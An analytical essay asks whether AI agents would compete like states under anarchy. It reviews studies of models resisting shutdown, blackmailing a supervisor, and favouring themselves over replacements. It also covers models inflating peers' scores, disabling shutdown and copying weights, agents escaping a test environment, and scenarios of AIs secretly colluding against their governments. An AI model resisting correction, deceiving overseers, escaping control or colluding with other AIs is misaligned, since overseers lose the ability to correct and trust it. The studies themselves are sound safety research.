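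Developers have their own reasons to reduce cheating. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. OpenAI's later model has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker. This shows that a competitive company can produce a leading model that rarely cheats in such tests, though it doesn't prove that the incident led OpenAI to retrain its models.

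### From selfish products to rival agents

If the covariance is positive and companies do spread deceptive AI, these AIs would be selfish towards users but not necessarily rivals of one another. Hendrycks often predicts that AIs will cooperate with each other because they are alike and can offer each other more than people can offer them. He calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans, since it helps to spread information like its own.

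Biologists explain much altruism between relatives with Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping a relative if r × b is greater than c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. If we treat two exact copies of a model as having an r of 1, selection would favour a sacrifice by one copy whenever the other gained more than the first lost. Copies shaped by such selection would have little reason to fear or arm against each other.

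Elsewhere in the same work, Hendrycks warns that AI agents pursuing their own goals could create an "anarchic free-for-all". He also suggests that AIs could band together, with human help, to restrain any that tried to dominate. He could hold both views if AIs cooperated within families of similar models and fought between families, much as he describes chimpanzees as loyal to their own troop and vicious towards others. But then the competing unit would be a family of models rather than an agent, and we would still need a reason for the families to attack each other. A model that hides its mistakes may win customers from a rival model, but this gives it no reason to fear that the rival will destroy it.

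In a market, companies also keep authority over their own agents and could settle conflicts between them. If agents escaped and copied themselves, no company would have authority over them, and selection would become blind. The agents might then come to value their own survival and have nobody to protect them, which is much closer to the condition that realists describe. In that case, the race would have led to anarchy among AI agents through the carelessness that let them escape, whether or not customers had ever preferred selfish products.

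## Whether AI agents take over the rivalries of those they work for

A race between companies or governments could lead to a struggle among AIs if some agents escaped, and it might also do so through delegation. Governments that distrust each other will delegate some of their work to AI agents, and one might expect those agents to distrust each other too.

Whether AI agents would take over the rivalries of those they work for depends on whom they seek power for. An AI that breaks into a foreign army's network on its government's orders is a tool in a rivalry between states. It would be competing for itself if it broke in because it feared the AI running on that network.

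These cases would differ if the two governments made peace and ordered their AIs to stand down. An AI that wanted power only for its government would obey, but one that wanted power for its own safety would have as much to fear as before, and perhaps more, since its government would need it less.

### Two claims about AIs that serve states

Hendrycks's textbook has only two sentences on AIs that advise leaders or help to run armed forces. The main claim is that these AIs "would seek power for the same reasons that states today seek power". Taken literally, this describes AIs that fear for their own survival, which fits the claim's place in his list of AIs that have no protector.

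An army's AI has an army to protect it, and is probably among the best-guarded software in the country. The more natural explanation is that the AI would seek power because its government, which has no authority above it, wants power. If so, the claim belongs a few pages earlier, where Hendrycks discusses people who use AIs to gain power and expects people to give some AIs open-ended goals, such as earning as much money as possible. An AI could seek power for these reasons without caring what happens to it.

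One of the book's definitions of power makes the two readings easy to confuse. "Prospective power" is the total size of the effects that an agent will probably have:

Power(π, s) = E[Σ γᵗ × |I(sₜ)|]

Here π is the agent's way of acting, s is its current situation, I(sₜ) is its impact at time t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later impact less weight. E is the average over possible courses of events. If an AI that commands drones has an impact of 10 in each of three periods and γ is 0.9, its prospective power is 10 + 9 + 8.1, or 27.1. The result is the same whether the AI follows a general's orders or has stopped obeying him. This is a sensible way to measure how much an AI could change the world, but it doesn't show whether the AI will serve a state or compete with it.

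Rendall and colleagues are more careful, but their argument has a similar gap. They write that several reasons to expect advanced AI to pursue "power and autonomy" resemble arguments in neorealism (structural realism). They think states and their leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. The most powerful AIs will therefore tend to come from states that want more influence abroad, and "those that do not prioritize power accumulation" will probably lose influence to those that do. They add the instrumental convergence argument that power helps with almost any goal.

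It isn't clear whether "those" are states or AIs. If they are states, this is the ordinary realist argument with AI as a new weapon. That would fit the next part of the sentence, which says that the result could be catastrophic even if the AI is aligned, since an ambitious government could do enormous harm with an obedient AI. If they are AIs, the argument is closer to the one about selection by the market. Neither reading gives an AI a reason of its own to want power. Instrumental convergence does, but it would apply equally to an AI built by a world government with no rivals.

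Demand from states is also a much better reason to expect AIs to be powerful than to expect them to be autonomous. A government that wants an AI to serve its interests has good reason to make it powerful and equally good reason to keep it obedient. The government might still give the AI a lot of freedom, because a machine that waits for permission is slow, but it would be accepting autonomy as a drawback in exchange for speed. So rivalry between states can explain why powerful AIs would be at work in world politics, but we need another reason to think they would work for themselves.

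### Faithful and unfaithful agents

That reason could come from what economists call the principal-agent problem. Someone who acts for another person often has different interests, and usually knows more about the work than that person does. A lawyer who charges by the hour may drag out a dispute that the client would like to settle, and the client can't easily tell whether the delay was necessary. With AI, the difference in knowledge could be even greater. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards an AI for its behaviour, that many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and that the trainers mostly don't know why the AI behaves as it does.

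How much harm an unfaithful agent can do depends partly on its authority. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes AI that advises people from AI authorized to act alone. An AI that only advises may still be in charge in practice if people come to rely on its advice and approve it with little thought. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises would not prevent an AI from shaping the options those humans see.

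Delegating to a faithful AI agent adds no new party to a rivalry. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes two hypothetical states, the Hegemon and the Challenger, that try to maximise their relative power, as in Mearsheimer's theory. Each is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the AGI will do whatever its state wants.

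AGI could make attacking look more attractive, because software is cheap to copy and leaders might believe that a war fought in computer networks would kill few people. A non-aggression pact between the two states would be hard to enforce if neither could detect the other's AGI inside its systems. But AGI might eventually help defenders more than attackers. The essay concludes that obedient AGI would not greatly increase the chance of conflict. One could dispute this, but the dispute would still be about what two governments would do.

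One reader of the essay replied that an AGI might stay obedient only up to a certain level of power, and that an arms race would push its operators to exceed that level. Another doubted that the AGI would work for the state. He thought the natural team would be the people who understand the technology, and that staff at rival companies, some of whom are friends, would not want to bomb each other. The Metasophist answered that a group with AGI would either become the government or lose control of the AGI to it, so other states would treat the group as a state.

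An AI may have several principals at once. A company trains it, officials give it tasks, and a leader may expect its personal loyalty. An AI that helped a president stay in office illegally would be loyal to him but not to the country. That would be a serious danger, but people would still be using the AI to gain power over other people.

An AI that is loyal to none of the companies or states may have no interest in their rivalries, and might, for instance, change sides. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggests that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them achieve world domination. He thinks the AI would do best to choose governments with little to lose and a lot to gain.

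Such an AI would be taking advantage of anarchy among states, because no authority above them could force a government to give up an AI it wanted to keep. The new host would also have a strong reason to protect the AI. So rivalry between states could help an AI escape its principal without creating any conflict between that AI and other AIs.

### A deal between the AIs

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a more complete betrayal. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each come to depend on a superintelligent AI that secretly has its own goals. The two AIs negotiate a treaty, which the governments welcome as a way out of their arms race, and design a new AI to enforce it. The new AI instead serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and humans lose control of the future.

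In one scenario, two rival governments each hand a great deal of power to their AI because they fear losing to the other. The AIs then make a deal and drop the quarrel, because neither cares which country wins. They cooperate under anarchy, since no authority above them could enforce the deal. The scenario shows that someone can expect states to race and their AIs to become disloyal, and still expect the AIs to make peace, though it is not evidence that such a deal is likely.

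A small calculation shows how disloyal the AIs would have to be. Suppose each AI gives a weight of a to its principal's payoff and a weight of 1 − a to its own, so that an AI with a equal to 1 is completely faithful. The payoffs are the same on both sides:

| Outcome | Payoff to each principal | Payoff to each AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rivalry continues | 4 | 2 |
| The AIs make a secret deal | 0 | 8 |

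To an AI, continued rivalry is worth 4a + 2(1 − a), or 2 + 2a, and the deal is worth 8(1 − a). The deal is better if a is below 0.6, so an AI that cares equally about its principal and itself (a = 0.5) would accept. But both AIs have to accept. If a is 0.5 for one AI and 0.9 for the other, the second will refuse and may well warn its government.

Supervision also helps. Suppose the governments have an even chance of discovering the deal in time, and discovery leaves the AIs with nothing and the principals with 4. The deal is then worth only 4 − 2a to an AI, so it is better only if a is below 0.5.

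The payoffs are invented, but the example's structure matters more than the numbers. Here, disloyalty alone leads the AIs to make a deal. To fight each other on their own account, they would also need a reason to prefer fighting to a deal. Fear that the other AI would cheat could be such a reason, but that fear would be about how the other AI would treat them, so they could not simply inherit it from their governments.

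### Wording that hides the actor

Loose wording makes it easy to miss these extra steps. An "AI race" could be a race to build AI or a race among AIs. "Winning" is ambiguous in the same way. In Donald Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, AI is the prize and a country is the winner. "AIs compete" could describe products in a market, programs in a tournament or agents that fear for their survival.

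An essay by A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how an argument can move from rivalry among nations and corporations to rivalry among AGIs. It claims that if several AGIs emerge, war among them is nearly certain. One passage begins by describing nations and corporations as already in an arms race. It then predicts that "some entities will view other AGIs as existential threats" to their security, economic dominance or military control, and concludes that someone will inevitably build a "hunter-killer" AGI to destroy the rest.

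Although the word "other" suggests that the entities are AGIs, it is companies and governments that worry about economic dominance and military control, and the "someone" who builds the hunter-killer is presumably human. With its actors named, the sentence would read, "Some governments and companies will see their rivals' AGIs as threats to their security, profits or military power." This follows fairly naturally from the arms race, and it implies that people will build weapons against AGIs. For AGIs to fight a war for their own sake, some of them would have to see other AGIs as threats to their own survival, and an arms race among humans is little evidence that they will.

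The essay does connect the two, by arguing that once a single hunter-killer exists, every other AGI must strike first to survive, even if 99% of them would prefer to cooperate. Even a weapon that was perfectly faithful to one state could threaten another state's AI. But the threatened AI would also have to care about being destroyed, and it would normally have an owner who wanted to protect it. The cooperative AGIs could also combine against the aggressor, as states do against a would-be hegemon. The essay avoids this difficulty by making the strong assumption that the attack would be instant and unnoticed.

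Academic writing can make the same mistake. *AI Arms and Influence*, the study of simulated nuclear crises, attributes to Mearsheimer the prediction that rivals will exploit "states (or models)" that show restraint. His prediction is about states. The models in the study were playing the leaders of states, so it may be reasonable to apply his theory to their play, but the phrase "states (or models)" equates a model with the state whose leader it plays.

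### Language models as heads of state

Researchers have run several experiments in which language models lead or advise states. An early one, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, placed eight AI "nation agents" in turn-based simulations. The same language model ran all eight agents in each simulation. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2 Chat and GPT-4-Base.

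In Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, most models escalated, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear war or other use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its behaviour.

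These models are now very old, but the design is still instructive. All eight agents ran on the same model, so their conflicts came from leading different countries. An agent competing for its own model's interests would have had no obvious reason to threaten the others.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

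In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No player ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Games between copies of the same model varied widely. One copy of Claude defeated another in seven turns, and Gemini's game against itself lasted nine. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force.

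The language models playing the leaders were given motives along with their roles. A biography described President Alpha as cautious but worried about appearing weak. Premier Beta was unpredictable and had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. Gemini, playing Beta, cited this reputation to justify a nuclear demonstration. In another game, Claude accepted a high risk of escalation partly because a show of weakness would end "my personal legacy". A politician could sensibly worry about these things, but a language model has no office or place in history to lose.

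Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting determined what the models did. He replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but not that they had anything of their own at stake, because all the territory and prestige in the games belonged to imaginary states.

GPT-5.2 did show something like a principal-agent problem. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, often because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight. Payne suspects that training with human feedback had given it a preference for restraint that only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. If he is right, the model sometimes served its imaginary country badly because of how its developer had trained it. This restraint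 was not an attempt at self-protection, and it encouraged opponents to escalate because they predicted that GPT-5.2 would not respond aggressively.

Jensen and colleagues had eight models advise real countries in 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models answered each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Most of these answers were threats, and each model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. That figure can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, which counts whole games with many turns.

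The models seem to have drawn on what they knew about each state. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The choice of state mattered more than the danger it was in. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by about eight percentage points at most. A structural realist might have expected a threat to survival to matter more than the name of the country. But states differ in their arsenals and enemies, and Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the variation may be good strategy.

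These results support a modest version of the claim that AI agents take over their principals' rivalries. An AI adviser may reproduce a state's habits and fears because its training data contains so much about them. Rendall and colleagues cite a related warning by the scholar James Johnson that AI trained on human data will build the biases of states and designers into weapons. Such an adviser could worsen a rivalry between states, but it would be an exaggerated version of its principal rather than a new competitor.

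Even this conclusion needs some caution, because the models often answered inconsistently. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game in which two fictional nations compete for a resource called "oranium". Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A model that refuses the direct question but plays the game may be acting a part, so its moves may not show what it would do as a real adviser.

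None of these experiments tests how AIs would treat one another if they were acting for themselves. A model that loses its imaginary country suffers no loss itself, and it has no reason to fear the model on the other side. A better test would let the two models talk in private and offer them a deal that harmed both states but gave both models something, such as more computing time. If they took it, the result would support the fear behind *AI 2027*. The researchers could then have the two governments make peace and order their agents to stand down. If the agents kept fighting after that order, that would be evidence of a rivalry between the AIs themselves.

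## Whether AI agents lack protection and want to survive

Agents that kept fighting after their governments had made peace would need something of their own to fight for. In the realist account, this would be their safety. An agent has to fight for its safety only if nobody else will protect it, and it would do so only if it wants to survive.

### Who protects an AI agent

States come closest to having no protector. The UN Security Council authorised the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but it could not act against Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because Russia has a veto. Companies have more protection, because the police and courts of their own country will act against a rival that burns down their data centre or steals their code, though they can do much less about a thief who works for a foreign government.

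An AI agent normally runs on hardware that belongs to someone subject to the law. Breaking into that hardware is a crime in most countries. The victim is the owner, who can call the police, sue the attacker or restore the agent from a backup.

This gives the agent some protection, but only where its interests match its owner's. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The company has suffered a serious loss, but the model now exists in one more place. If the company instead deletes an old model that no customer wants, it has probably broken no law, yet the model may be gone for good. The law treats livestock similarly, since it punishes someone who steals a cow but allows the farmer to send it to slaughter.

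Legal protection also requires identifying the attacker. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household whose AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use the contractor's network. If a swarm like this attacked another agent, the victim's owner might have nobody to sue.

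Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new legal entity run by AIs that could hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name. An attack on its computing power would be an offence against the A-corp itself, which comes closer to protecting the agents that run it. But humans would own the A-corp, and the proposal is mainly a way to hold AIs responsible for the harm they do.

An owner who can delete an agent is a different kind of authority from a police force. The police are supposed to protect all citizens, useful or not, and the law limits what the police may do to them. An owner has no such duty to an agent.

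Yet an agent whose owner can delete it isn't living under anarchy either. Under anarchy, a state can make itself safer by building a stronger army. The agent would gain little safety by becoming stronger than other agents, and its strength might alarm the owner into deleting it. It would do better to be useful, hide its faults or escape. Its position resembles that of the Somalis who had reason to fear Siad Barre's government before the country fell into anarchy.

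Agents might still compete under such an owner. If a company kept the best of ten agents and deleted the rest, an agent that wanted to survive would have a reason to sabotage the other nine. But the company could end this contest by changing its rule, and nobody can end competition among the great powers that way. The kind of competition realists describe would require agents that no owner can control or protect, such as agents that have escaped.

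### What would have to survive

For Mearsheimer, a state survives if it keeps its sovereignty. Even states sometimes choose not to survive, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990. But such cases are rare, and it is usually obvious whether a state still exists.

Companies fit the survival premise less well. Managers may fight to keep a firm independent while its shareholders would happily sell it for a good price. An AI could also outlast its company, since creditors would probably sell a valuable model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its constitution for its model Claude, says it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells, and will look for ways to do so even if it ceases to operate. A model that cared about its own survival might therefore have little reason to care whether its maker won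 the AI race.

With an AI agent, it isn't even clear what would have to survive. There are at least four candidates:

| What might survive | What would end it | What it could outlast |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy, with its memory of the task | Stopping it and discarding the memory | A move to other machines |
| A set of weights | Deleting every stored copy | The end of any one conversation |
| A model family, such as the successive versions of Claude | Its developer abandoning the whole line | The retirement of one version |
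| A goal | The loss of every agent that pursues it | The deletion of one agent, if others share the goal |

Suppose a thousand identical copies of a model are cataloguing a library, and each cares only that someone finishes the catalogue. If an attacker deletes one copy, the other 999 can each do about 0.1% more work to make up for it, so the deleted copy has lost almost nothing it cared about. A conquered state, by contrast, loses its sovereignty, and no identical state carries on in its place.

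This changes the security game in which an actor gets 4 if both sides show restraint, 3 or 2 if it arms, and 0 if it is caught unarmed. If one of the thousand copies is caught unarmed, the loss is only about a thousandth of the 4, so its payoff is roughly 3.996 instead of 0. Restraint is then better than arming whatever the other actor does.

The result would be different if the attacker could delete all thousand copies and the stored weights, which would be much more like conquest. It would also be different if each copy wanted to finish the catalogue itself, a kind of goal that Arbel and colleagues call "indexical". Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI trained to be helpful might similarly want to be the one that helps. Deleting such a copy would defeat its goal, even if other copies survived.

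Retraining may also threaten a goal-directed agent's goals more than being switched off would. For example, an AI's only goal might be to protect a forest. If its owner switches it off, the forest loses a defender. If its owner instead retrains it to maximize timber production, the forest also gains a capable enemy, although the AI appears to have survived. States are different. France was still a state, with many of the same enemies, after the revolution replaced its king with a republic.

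There is some evidence that models can act to protect their goals. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which models tried to copy their weights elsewhere to keep retraining from changing their goals. They also point out that a promise to preserve an AI's weights will persuade it to accept shutdown only if the preserved version shares its goals. But retraining an agent requires control of its weights, so the threat of retraining usually comes from its owner. An agent that wanted to avoid retraining would therefore have a reason to escape from people before it had a reason to arm against other AIs.

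### Whether models resist shutdown

The usual reason for expecting AI agents to want to survive is that survival helps with a wide range of goals. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a widely cited version of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have many goals at once. An assistant might want to finish its work but also to respect its user's wishes, which would give it a reason to stop when the user asks. Experiments can partly settle which reason is stronger.

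Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

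An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The main criticism of this design is that it gives the model two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

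| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| That it should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The measure was strict, since even a model that paused to save its work counted as failing to comply. When the model didn't comply, its written reasoning showed it trying to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of these cases in the first version, and 89% in the second, the reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions caused the behaviour, but they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

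One reader of the post objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will try to stay on to finish a task. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers answered that a model might resist a shutdown that would interrupt its current task even if it has no general tendency to preserve itself. Both could be right about the experiment, but the realist argument needs the general tendency, because an agent that wants to stay on only until it has solved some maths problems has no reason to prepare for an attack next year.

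Another Palisade finding suggests that at least some models respond to a threat to their survival. According to Arbel and colleagues, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that they were the only copy and would never run again. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, the threat of being wiped made no difference once the instructions were clear. So if these models wanted to survive, that desire was probably weak enough for a clear instruction to override it.

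A better-known experiment has a similar weakness. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. But according to Kahn, Google DeepMind later found that blackmail and similar schemes in such tests stemmed largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing.

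Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models without using shutdown commands. They gave each model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether the better one should replace the one in use. Each model answered once as the current system and once as its possible replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured itself in both roles, which required judging the same scores differently.

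Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. Models playing the current system then invented drawbacks to switching, which they dismissed when they played the replacement.

These results show a bias, but the "self" a model favoured was a role it had just received in a prompt. A debater who argues for whichever side the organisers assign is biased in the same way without caring who wins. Migliarini and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't reveal motives.

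They also found that the bias depended on how the prompt described the model's successor. For one version of the Chinese model Qwen3, the rate fell from 77% to 68% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, and rose to 81% when it mentioned a comparison with a competitor. In a separate test with real product names and scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. If models have anything like an interest in survival, it may partly be an interest in the survival of their model family. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with worse scores.

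Training can also make a model argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When it then played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it argued clearly for its own continuation, but it did not refuse orders or lie. This is little evidence of what models want by default, but it means that a developer could make the premise that AI agents want to survive more or less true.

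Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious limitations, above all that artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use. The rating doesn't mean that self-preservation is unlikely. They also warn that the review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it can't settle how more capable agents would behave on longer tasks.

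### Models that protect other models

Realists expect actors under anarchy to see one another as possible threats. If AI agents saw each other this way, they would have little reason to save another agent from deletion, unless it was a useful ally. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by computer scientists at two Californian universities, found that models often try to save other models anyway.

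The researchers gave eight models ordinary tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another AI's work or managing the files that held its weights. Doing the task properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all of them sometimes did. They inflated the other AI's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some pretended to follow instructions when they thought people were watching.

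The rates varied with the model and the method. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another AI's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the shutdown was unethical. All the models gave some protection even to uncooperative AIs, though less than to trusted ones.

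The presence of another AI also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI, and in 1% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other AI without a partner. This is nearly the opposite of a security dilemma, in which actors protect themselves because they fear each other.

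The criticism that the prompts overstressed the models' goals is weaker here. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompts contained no such language. But her team doesn't know why the models acted as they did. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns in human writing or applying a rule against harm too broadly. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the models had a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity".

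Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for its own successor over Claude may still be compatible with solidarity among all AIs, because the two studies tested different things. A model might want a model from its own family to get a job without wanting the rival deleted.

A realist could answer that states also protect each other against a common danger, and in these scenarios the danger came from people. The other AI was sometimes unhelpful but did not threaten the model judging it. The finding counts against the idea that AIs regard other AIs as threats by default, but it doesn't show what they would do if one could delete the other. An experiment could test this by giving each AI the power to shut the other down.

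Agents have also cooperated outside experiments of this kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face incident, and that some risked their own tasks by doing so.

### How far the two premises hold

| Actor | Nobody is bound to protect it | It wants to survive |
|---|---|---|
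| States | Holds | Holds, with rare exceptions |
| Companies | Holds in part: the law protects them at home, but less well against foreign attackers | Holds in part: shareholders may prefer to sell or close the firm |
| AI agents | Depends on whether they have an owner who is able and willing to protect them | Depends on their training, how long their goals will take, and whether a copy or successor could achieve those goals instead |

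An AI agent would both lack protection and want to survive if it had escaped its owner, had a goal that would take years and wanted to achieve that goal personally. An escaped agent with thousands of copies that had the same goal would also lack protection, but it would have much less reason to fight for its own survival.

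## Whether AI agents can read intentions and keep promises

Two escaped agents that both wanted to survive would not need to fight if they could make a deal and rely on each other to keep it. Realists expect this to be hard for states, because no state can be certain of another's intentions or make another keep its word. Software agents might do better, since one program can read another's code.

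### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states don't avoid this loss by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

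Fearon shows that such a split exists whenever the rivals agree on their chances of winning, don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize finely enough. He therefore thinks it is inadequate to say that wars happen because no authority prevents them. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but not why they miss a deal that both would prefer. He makes the same complaint about the usual arguments from the security dilemma. He finds three explanations that are consistent with rational leaders:

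- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent them to get a better deal.
- Commitment problems: a deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it, and nobody could hold it to its promise.
- Indivisible goods: the rivals want something that they can't share.

In the $100 example, private information can remove every acceptable split. If both states feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. The same is true whenever each state puts its own chance of winning above 70%. Talking may not correct the mistake, because a weak state has reason to claim that it is strong.

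Commitment problems can cause a war even if both states know all the relevant facts. Suppose the two states have $100 to divide every year for five years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A war in the first year is worth $230 to each state, which is half of $500 minus the $20 cost of fighting. An even split every year is worth $250, so both prefer it. But suppose one state's chance of winning will rise to 90% in the second year. It will then have no reason to keep giving its rival half, because war will be worth only $20 to the rival (10% of $400, minus $20). Even if the declining state gets the whole $100 in the first year, it can count on only about $120 in total, so it does better to fight at once for an expected $230.

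Fearon is less convinced that indivisible goods explain wars. A quarrel over who should be king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War, but in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as a war would spare both sides the fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

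AI agents should find it easier than kings to take turns. For example, two agents that want the same server could use it on alternate days. Companies can usually divide a market or pay each other, within the limits of competition law. For states, lasting dominance through superintelligence comes closest to an indivisible good. They could try to control a superintelligence jointly, but each would have to trust the other not to seize it, which supports Powell's view. So the main questions for agents, companies and states are whether they can learn each other's intentions and keep their promises.

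### What states and companies can know and promise

Private information and commitment problems are serious for states, and AI may make them worse. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states competing over AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already crippled its forces, so both sides could expect to win. They also think AI might help by monitoring arms control agreements and letting countries make binding commitments, although countries could use such commitments to make threats as well as to keep the peace.

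Companies can read each other's intentions and rely on each other's promises much more easily than states can. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits the way he explains costly wars, since both sides could save money by settling. But a court can order each company to hand over documents, which reduces private information, and can enforce a settlement. Rivals in different countries get less help of this kind.

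### Programs that read each other

AI agents might not need a court to enforce their promises. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file. One program can therefore read another before deciding what to do.

Tennenholtz applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Ordinarily both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other. He proposes this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

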